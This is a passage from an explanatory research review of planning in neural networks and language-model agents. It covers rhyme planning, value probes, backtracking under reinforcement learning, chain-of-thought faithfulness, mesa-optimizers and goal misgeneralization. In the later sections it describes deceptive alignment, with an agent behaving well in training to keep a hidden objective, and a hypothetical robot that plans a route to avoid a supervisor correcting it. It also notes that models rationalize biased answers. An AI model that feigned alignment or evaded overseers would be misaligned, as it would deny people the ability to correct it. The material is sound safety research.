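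In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and changing its rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but hardly plan backward in couplets. Near the end of the second line, certain features cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

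Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call hidden planning universal. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, to change a planned rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over lines ending in each sound, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at the end of a new first line. Models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without the intervention. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the preceding words led towards it.

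The studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the effect largely to two attention heads, which usually influence word choice only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in the larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". A model could therefore score higher on the gap-filling test by planning only the last few words of a line.

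The position of an edit also matters, because changing the activations at the last word of the first line changes the word that the second line has to rhyme with. A model that only looked back at this word when it needed a rhyme would also produce the new sound, without planning. Ma and Rui therefore separately replaced the activations at the last word and at the line break with those from a line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model then wrote the other rhyme, with 100 completions for each figure.

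| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break. Replacing the activations there in a single layer changed the rhyme in 63% of completions, and five attention heads accounted for most of this effect. The largest Qwen and Llama models also held the coming rhyme at the line break, where linear probes could read it, but they did not rely on it. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the difference between the models is too large for that to matter much. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

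This kind of planning does not require reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues found it in base models, which have learned only from text, although models trained further to follow instructions generally scored higher. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why later training might help. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word even after the model predicts badly, so a model that predicts "a" where the text has "an" never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own earlier output, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

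Hidden plans with many steps are harder to learn. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to solve problems that required many unwritten look-ahead steps, so the architecture evidently permits such plans. But that training included easier problems with fewer steps. *The Depth Ceiling* instead trains each model on problems of one depth and gives it a learning signal only when every hidden step is right. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer creates a similar difficulty, because a hidden procedure that gets four of five steps right may receive no reward.

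### When estimates of value do not decide the action

A model writing a rhyme has to foresee its own words, and an agent also has to foresee what its actions will do. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent the values of their possible actions and whether these values determine which actions the models take. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks.

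In Grid, the agent crosses a five-by-five board and sees only the four squares next to it, but its prompt includes a map of everything it has seen. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a description. The agents often repeated the same sequences of actions. Qwen2.5-7B repeated a back-and-forth pattern in 81% of its Grid episodes and reached the goal in only 13%.

In Grid, the researchers defined a move's value by the remaining distance to the goal on the known map, treating unseen squares as open. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the agent 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the available actions from the model's activations. The probes ranked actions well even where a wall forced a detour, so they were not measuring only the straight-line distance to the goal.

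The probes were often right when the agents were wrong. The researchers then tried to use the decoded values to improve the agents' choices. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little consistent effect, so they developed a method called Natural Value Transport.

1. Take two prompts that differ only in whether one square is blocked or open.
2. Record the difference in the model's activations, Δh, and the difference in the values that the probe decodes, Δv.
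3. Over many such pairs, fit a matrix B so that BΔv comes as close as possible to Δh.
4. When the probe prefers a different action from the one the agent is about to take, choose a change in value, δv, that favours the probe's action, and add a multiple of Bδv to the activations.

The table shows how often the probe ranked the actions correctly while the agent chose a worse one, and how the agents performed with and without this steering. Performance is the success rate for Grid and the average reward, between 0 and 1, for WebShop.

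| Task and model | Probe right, agent wrong | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Steering improved every result. The Grid figures come from only 100 maps, so chance could explain the smallest gain, six extra successes for GPT-OSS-20B. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values of their actions but don't reliably use those values, which they call value-policy dissociation. This dissociation resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, in which the right move ranks first partway through the network and then falls below another move.

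Alternatively, the probe itself might work out part of the ranking from the map encoded in the activations, even if the model never computes a value. The map is in the prompt, the researchers could decode it from the activations almost perfectly, and the probe was trained on correct answers. Luo and colleagues compared the Grid probe with a simple distance rule. Training the same kind of probe on the raw map, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, would show how much of the ranking the probe itself works out.

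Successful steering does not settle this either. The two prompts in each Grid pair differ in an obstacle as well as in value, and the researchers acknowledge that more than value may change inside the model. Their edit could work by making the model respond more strongly to a wall. The study is firm evidence that the model contained enough information for a better choice, but it is less clear that the model had already evaluated the choices.

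All these measurements also come from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The Qwen models have no separate reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS-20B used its lowest reasoning setting. A model that reasons in writing might use the same information properly. Repeating the measurements after several hundred tokens of reasoning, and again after reinforcement learning on the task, would show whether either makes the agent's choices consistent with the decoded values.

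### Does reinforcement learning teach backtracking?

A model that plans in text might propose a step, work out its consequences, find that the step fails, and go back to try another. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to do this, or it could make the model more often use a skill it had already learned from text.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows mathematically how reinforcement learning could teach a model to backtrack. The paper represents reasoning as finding a path through a simple graph, and compares training on examples of the shortest path with reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the goal. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them may not learn how to recover from one. In reinforcement learning, the model takes wrong turns itself, and training can reward the attempts that recover.

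As a simplified example, suppose a route has ten junctions, each with one correct branch and one dead end. A model that returns to the start after every dead end and guesses afresh needs about 1,024 attempts on average, because it must guess right ten times in a row. A model that returns to the last junction and takes the other branch makes five wrong turns on average and never more than ten. In the paper's graph, a model trained on shortest paths can likewise need exponentially long searches, while reinforcement learning leads to efficient ones. Another model trained on the successful model's written searches also learns to backtrack, so a model can acquire this skill by imitation if the examples include mistakes.

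The training text of real language models, unlike a dataset of shortest paths, already contains people correcting themselves. Experiments with such models give more support to the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing patterns. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate at mathematics, but the model did not write "recheck" more often, and "retry" and "alternatively" did not become much more common. Counting words is a crude test, since a model can compare alternatives without using any of these words, but it does show that accuracy can rise without the model visibly reconsidering its work more often.

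*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* describes a broader argument for amplification, due to Yue and colleagues (2025). It relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues observed that base models can match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions on this measure. The table shows how that can happen, using invented numbers for two problems.

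| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average, at least one success in 100 attempts | 93% | 50% |

Training makes the model far more useful on a single attempt, but here it has only concentrated probability on a solution that the base model could already find, and has lost another. This comparison is reasonable evidence about which problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence about whether it backtracks, because a hundred separate attempts can substitute for backtracking. A base model might reach the answer once through a lucky series of correct steps and never recover from a mistake.

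The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained two models on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model learned from written searches with backtracking and the other from direct solutions. Both were then trained with GRPO on the same data as before, which affected them in different ways and to different degrees. This fits the "thought MDP" described earlier, where reward teaches an agent to think only if thinking already leads to better behaviour.

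Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can in principle teach backtracking, but in pretrained models it has more clearly strengthened existing abilities. The mathematics experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the result could differ for larger models trained for much longer. Even if training only strengthens an existing ability, an agent that seldom compared alternatives before training and usually does so afterwards has become more of a planner.

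### How far written reasoning shows the planning

An agent's written reasoning looks like search, in the strict sense that Taufeeque and colleagues use, if it lists several courses of action, predicts the result of each and picks the best. But it counts as search only if the text determines the action. The model may instead have chosen the action first and then written a comparison that supports it.

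Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that when they biased models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers. According to Maar and colleagues, newer reasoning models do the same. They point out that such a model must represent the answer before it begins the explanation, so this is hidden planning too. The answer shapes the reasoning, much as "rabbit" shapes the line leading up to it.

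A model's account of its own method can also be wrong even when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Like Llama3-8B, it combines several rules, including one that estimates the sum (near 92) and one that finds its last digit (5). Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example shows that self-reports are unreliable, but it doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer has no effect on that answer.

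Other evidence suggests that models do not usually work out their reasoning far in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from a model's activations as it reasoned in writing. The probes' five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. The probes could predict further ahead in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern, but in those tasks a probe could succeed even if the model had no plan. The probes may also have missed some plans, because these figures come from the network's last layer, which mainly prepares the next token, and because a plan could take a form that the probes cannot read. The results make it less likely that a model has a full solution ready and copies it out, but they don't rule out that it decides on the final answer early.

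How much the text reveals therefore probably depends on the task. When one forward pass is enough to choose an action, the written reasoning may have no effect on the choice. But if the choice needs more sequential computation than one pass allows, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, so a reader is more likely to find the plan there. Even then, the model could rely on only a few of the words, or use them in a way that differs from their ordinary meaning.

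Researchers can test this by editing the text, as they edit activations in the Sokoban network. Suppose an agent writes that a corridor is blocked and then turns left. They could change the sentence to say that the corridor is open, let the agent continue, and see whether it goes through. If it does, the written prediction affects the action. If it still turns left, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have made its choice before writing, or checked the map again and ignored the false sentence.

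## What the answer changes about the risk of misaligned planning

An agent can plan well but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Many AI safety researchers consider this more dangerous than ordinary malfunction, because a planner could reach a wrong goal in ways that never came up in training. The Sokoban agent is harmless, but Taufeeque and colleagues present it as proof that training can produce agents that plan towards learned goals. Agents that only follow heuristics can pursue wrong goals too, so the extra risk from planning depends on what it lets an agent do that heuristics do not.

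### The argument about mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its mechanism. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

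Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base objective" for the quantity that training optimizes, which in reinforcement learning is the expected return. If training produces a network that runs a search of its own, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the base objective, and training keeps whichever mesa-objective happens to produce good scores. The inner alignment problem is the problem of making the two objectives agree.

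The main condition that favours a mesa-optimizer is variety in the task. Suppose that a task has N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and that training can apply a total amount P of optimisation. It can spend part of this, f(x), on building a search procedure that contributes an amount x in every situation the agent meets. It must divide the rest among the situations, so each one gets

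(P − f(x)) / N + x

With the invented values P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best choice for 4 kinds of situation is x = 2, and each situation gets 26, hardly more than the 25 it would get without search. For 20 kinds, the best choice is x = 10, and each gets 10 instead of 5. Search helps more as the variety grows. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that the situations have nothing in common. But in Sokoban, the rule against pushing boxes into corners applies to nearly every level, so well-tuned heuristics can cover more than the formula allows.

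Other conditions also favour search. A network with too few weights to store a separate answer for each case must use a more general method. Memory helps by letting the network save intermediate results, and predicting what people will do may require machinery for reasoning about goals. By contrast, penalising the network's running time should favour ready-made heuristics. A search procedure built in by the designers also reduces the benefit of learning another.

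The mesa-objective could differ from the base objective because training may reward the pursuit of either equally. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. A substitute goal can also save computation. People seek food and avoid pain without working out how either affects their number of descendants, which is roughly what evolution selected for. A system can also learn to pursue a substitute before it has learned how the substitute relates to the reward.

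A limitation in the search can even hide a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well as long as it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. The robot would behave worse if it reasoned better, so they call this suboptimality alignment.

### How well the Sokoban agent fits the conditions

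The Sokoban network meets most of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019 for mesa-optimizers to arise. Its design dates from that same year, although they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Its 900,000 training levels all have different layouts, and it has fewer than one and a half weights per level. It keeps a memory between moves and has no built-in search. Computing within a move does not reduce the reward, so training does not penalise it. The network began to benefit from extra thinking time early in training, so ordinary gradient descent can find a procedure that uses this time, at least in this architecture.

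Some of the conditions seem unnecessary. Sokoban involves no people to predict. Memory may not be essential either, since Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that their ResNet, which has no memory, also causally represents a plan. They did not show how the ResNet forms the plan.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the conditions all held at once. To test the effect of variety, researchers could train the same architecture on 100, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, then look for the kernels that extend routes. Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 levels, but they compared how well the networks played and did not examine their weights.

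### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite the network's route-building process and its value-like activations as evidence. The activations don't reflect the step penalty, so the learned values differ from those the training reward implies. The researchers call this difference benign.

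The network favours short routes only because they get a head start in its search. This is harmless in ordinary play, but it is a small example of something like suboptimality alignment. If a designer improved the search so that it completed every route before choosing, the preference for short routes could disappear, as it did when the researchers removed the head start. The network then took a few extra steps, but in another system a better search could remove a more important restraint.

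A more serious objection is that the Sokoban network's "objective" may be only a description of what the whole process tends to achieve, just as "keeping water in" describes what a bottle cap does. In a conventional search program such as A*, the goal test is a separate piece of code, so a programmer can replace it and the same search will look for something else. Nobody has found a separate part like this in the Sokoban network. The filters that place marks beside targets, the negative values at walls and the kernels' bias toward straight lines all influence which route the network chooses, but no known component scores a finished route.

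Defenders of the claim could reply that the definition requires an explicit objective but doesn't require that the objective be replaceable. The network represents the targets in separate channels and ranks routes by strength. A route-finding program with its destination hard-coded throughout would be badly engineered, but it would still be searching for a route. The comparison with a bottle cap also leaves out the fact that the network produces different routes when its representation of the board changes.

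Researchers could make the disagreement more concrete by editing the target channels so that an empty floor square registers as a target. If the routes, the stopping points and the agent's own walking all reorganised around that square, the target representation would work as an input to the planner. This edit would only move the goal. A harder test would be to change what counts as success without retraining the rest of the network, for instance by making the agent keep boxes off the targets.

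For now, the agent counts as a "mesa-optimizer" only if both "search" and "objective" are defined broadly, since any objective it has seems to be spread through its weights. Even then, the agent shows that model-free training can produce planning but gives little information about how far a planner's objective can drift from the reward.

### Wrong goals without planning

Researchers have observed larger differences between reward and behaviour in agents that nobody has shown to plan. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

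Researchers trained feed-forward networks with PPO on generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable place, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Further tests suggested that the policy had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it.

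An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the researchers measured how often it would hit an invisible coin as a baseline. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline implied. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports similar figures, with a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels getting the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent getting it in 55.50%. The small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better, rather than from attraction to the coin. A second agent, which kept learning on the test levels without reward information, did turn back for the coin.

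Langosco and colleagues found other substitute goals too. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though this only delayed the reward.

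The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents earned it only by reaching the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes failures that occur despite a correct reward from goal misspecification, where the reward fails to express what people want.

None of this behaviour requires planning. The rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way" would produce the CoinRun result without predicting anything beyond the next obstacle. A feed-forward network might look ahead within one pass, as Leela does, but nothing in these results suggests that the CoinRun agent did. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation uses behaviour alone, so a well-chosen set of rules can meet it. The definition applies when an agent earns little reward and its actions are, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a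 mixture of arbitrary fixed ones.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explicitly drop any requirement that a system represent its goal. Under their definition, the system must still be able to do the intended task, but its behaviour fits a different one. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When the expression was "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model often asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The misgeneralised goal was to ask at least one question, and a habit copied from the examples is enough to explain the behaviour.

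Their experiments also show why a wrong goal can do more harm when the agent is competent. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert around obstacles, which takes skill but, again, doesn't require planning. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and its losses mounted, although it could observe the negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost far less reward.

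### What each answer predicts

Under the definitions of planning and heuristics, a pure planner and a pure rule-follower with the same wrong goal would behave differently. The table compares them.

| | Planner | Rule-follower | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence in new situations | Remains competent while actions have the effects it expects | Remains competent while familiar features call for the same response | A planner can work out a new route, while a rule repeats an old response |
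| Coherence of errors | Different actions lead to the same wrong outcome | The same responses lead to different outcomes | A planner adjusts its actions to reach the outcome |
| More thinking time | Reaches the wrong goal more often, within the limits of its planning | No gain from one-step rules, some from long chains | Extra steps let a planner examine more consequences |
| Reading intentions before action | Possible if it stores its plan in a readable form | Only the next action, or a forecast from its habits | A rule-follower may have no representation of later steps |
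| Editing the goal | One edit may be enough if the planner keeps its goal separate | Probably requires changing many rules | Rules can each contain part of the goal |
| Pursuing a hidden aim over many steps | Possible if it can predict how people will react | Possible only where training has rewarded the right sequence of habits | Concealment in a new situation depends on foreseeing discovery |

Real agents fall between the two columns. The Sokoban network plans routes, but only over a limited range, and it may use heuristics to order its boxes. The predictions about reading and editing also depend on more than whether an agent plans, since a planner could store its plan in a form that nobody can decode.

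*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* makes a related point about agents that plan with a learned model. A more accurate transition model normally reduces mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings, but if the agent's internal measure of reward is wrong, better predictions help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### One wrong goal in two robots

Imagine two warehouse robots that earned reward for bringing parcels to the collection bay. A blue mat lay in the bay throughout training, and both learned to put parcels on it. They behave alike in the training warehouse, but one plans its routes and the other follows rules such as "when carrying a parcel, head for blue" and "when blocked, turn left".

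Then someone moves the mat to a storeroom. While the storeroom door is open, both robots take parcels there, and an observer sees them make the same mistake. When the door is closed, the rule-follower turns left, reaches the wall and circles. The planner predicts that pressing a switch across the hall will open the door, so it moves away from the mat, presses the switch, and then delivers the parcel to the wrong room.

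A supervisor now starts taking parcels back. The short route passes her desk, takes 20 steps and has an 80% chance of ending with the parcel back in the bay. Another route takes 35 steps and avoids the desk. If the planner can predict her behaviour, and counts a parcel on the mat as worth 1 with γ = 0.99, it computes

short route: 0.2 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.16

long route: 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70

The robot takes the long route, treating the supervisor as it would a door that is usually locked. This looks like concealment, but the robot is not trying to deceive anyone. The rule-follower goes straight past the desk and loses four out of five parcels.

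The rule-follower could also learn to avoid the desk if training continued on the reward that produced its rules, because trips around the desk would earn more of that reward. But training on the intended reward, which is given for parcels in the bay, would correct the error instead. The planner can evade the supervisor without further training, which is the strongest reason to worry more about planners. This reason applies only if the planner's transition model includes people, since a robot that could predict only doors and corridors would also pass the desk.

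More computing time helps the planner if the robot needs it to find the longer route. It also gives the operators a chance to see that the route leads to the storeroom before the robot moves, if they can read the route. With the rule-follower, they would have to simulate the warehouse and watch where the rules lead, which could work well because the rules are simple.

### Reading plans and editing goals

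Results from the Sokoban agent offer some support for reading an agent's plans as a safety method. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that, on hard levels, a probe predicted where boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. A monitor with that much warning could stop an agent before an irreversible push. But the Sokoban agent's representation had one place for each board square, and few other systems are so easy to read. A language-model agent's written reasoning may show its plan, but only to the extent that the text guides its actions.

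An engineer who can read a robot's plan may also still not know its goal. During training the mat was in the bay, so both robots' planned routes looked correct. To discover the goal, an engineer would have to move the mat in simulation and see whether the planned route led to the mat or the bay. This works only if the engineer thinks to vary the right feature.

Editing a plan leaves the goal in place. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's activations to force it to follow a poor plan. When they stopped, it usually formed and followed a better one. The edits also often failed when they would have made the agent push a box into an obvious dead end. The 82.5% success rate given earlier for edits to the box plan counts a case as a success if at least one alternative direction worked without such a blunder. The average rate over all alternative directions was 49.3%. The old plan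 may have survived in neighbouring squares, so these results don't prove that a stored goal was correcting the edits. But an operator who changes only the next few steps should expect a planner to return to its original aim.

A lasting correction would have to change what the planner aims for, and the Sokoban network's objective seems to have no single location. The maze agent's cheese channels are closer to being one, but editing them changed where the agent went rather than what it sought. Designers could make editing easier by building the search themselves and training a separate model of the reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this allows more direct control of the objective, but a learned reward model can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. They also warn that if training penalises goals that inspectors dislike, the inspectors must be better at finding such goals than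 the system is at hiding them.

### Search and deception

Hubinger and colleagues' example of what they call deceptive alignment makes the clearest case for treating internal search as the main danger. They imagine an agent on a three-by-three grid that is rewarded for reaching corner A, but whose own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are used for training. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.

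Behaving well in training is therefore the better plan for this agent. To adopt it, the agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understand that training selects for something other than that objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. The rule-follower in the table could not derive the strategy from these facts. Someone reading the planning agent's plans during training would see only a route to A, so short-term monitoring would miss the problem.

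The Sokoban agent offers almost no evidence about this danger. Its levels are separate puzzles, and the board contains no information about how training changes the network. Finding a route planner in the agent makes it more credible that training can produce planning nobody designed, which is one part of the argument. The more worrying parts concern what information the planner has and how far into the future its objective extends.

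Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives an agent a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The CoinRun agent is some evidence that search is unnecessary, at least for simple goals. It consistently heads for the end of the level, even though a few rules could explain this behaviour.

### Context-dependent drives

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory challenges the assumption of a single objective more directly. On their account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in the kinds of situation where those computations were active. Over time this produces many "shards", which are context-dependent influences on decisions. A child who has enjoyed juice may acquire a shard that activates when juice is nearby and favours actions that lead to it. As the child learns more about the world, the same shard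 can favour longer plans for getting juice.

An agent with several drives could plan without having one mesa-objective for all situations. While one drive is active, it could be as determined and resourceful as a planner with a single objective. The maze agent, which is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, fits this description. Leela does too, to some extent, since its look-ahead competes with a preference for safe moves.

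The theory is hard to test because, with enough drives and contexts, it can describe almost any behaviour after the fact. A single objective that weighs cheese against distance could also describe much of what the maze agent does. The theory becomes useful when it predicts which drive will be active in a new situation, or what will remain after researchers remove one. If the theory is right, tests in familiar contexts could miss a dangerous drive, and editing out one unwanted goal could leave others intact. Conflicting drives might also make long projects less likely to succeed, because the agent could abandon a plan when the context changed. This would depend on how well a drive could keep influencing plans after its original trigger had gone.

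### Whether failures become less coherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failures look like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal at all. They ran language models many times on the same task and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average result, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a vehicle should stop at position 0. If it always stops at 4, the mean squared error is 16 and the incoherence is 0. If it stops at 4 half the time and at −4 the other half, the mean squared error is still 16, but the average position is 0, so all of the error is variance and the incoherence is 1.

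The tests covered multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Errors became less coherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly less coherent, although their accuracy was similar. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

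Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer's steps towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias shrank faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably. But these networks learned to copy individual steps and never trained on their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards the result of a whole sequence of steps, which could teach an agent to correct its errors along the way.

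Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio and cannot support this conclusion. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" by this measure, yet it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argues that small networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a wrong goal. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The study measures how consistent errors are between runs, not whether a model's errors within a single run serve a common goal. In the current version of their blog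 post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result about reasoning length. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the available answers, while longer arguments can justify more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

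The incoherence measure also cannot separate planners from rule-followers. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the same level every time has an incoherence near 0, whether it planned its moves or followed a rule. A planner with a fixed wrong goal could have high incoherence if it had too little time and stopped at a different half-finished plan on each attempt. More computation could then make its failures more consistent. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to change the agent's surroundings and check whether its different actions keep leading to the same unintended result.

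Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion. Their tasks had correct answers or tests to aim for, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. If designers train a capable system on a badly chosen reward, they expect the resulting bias to account for most of its errors as its other mistakes disappear. The system would then fail consistently, because it had learned what its training rewarded.
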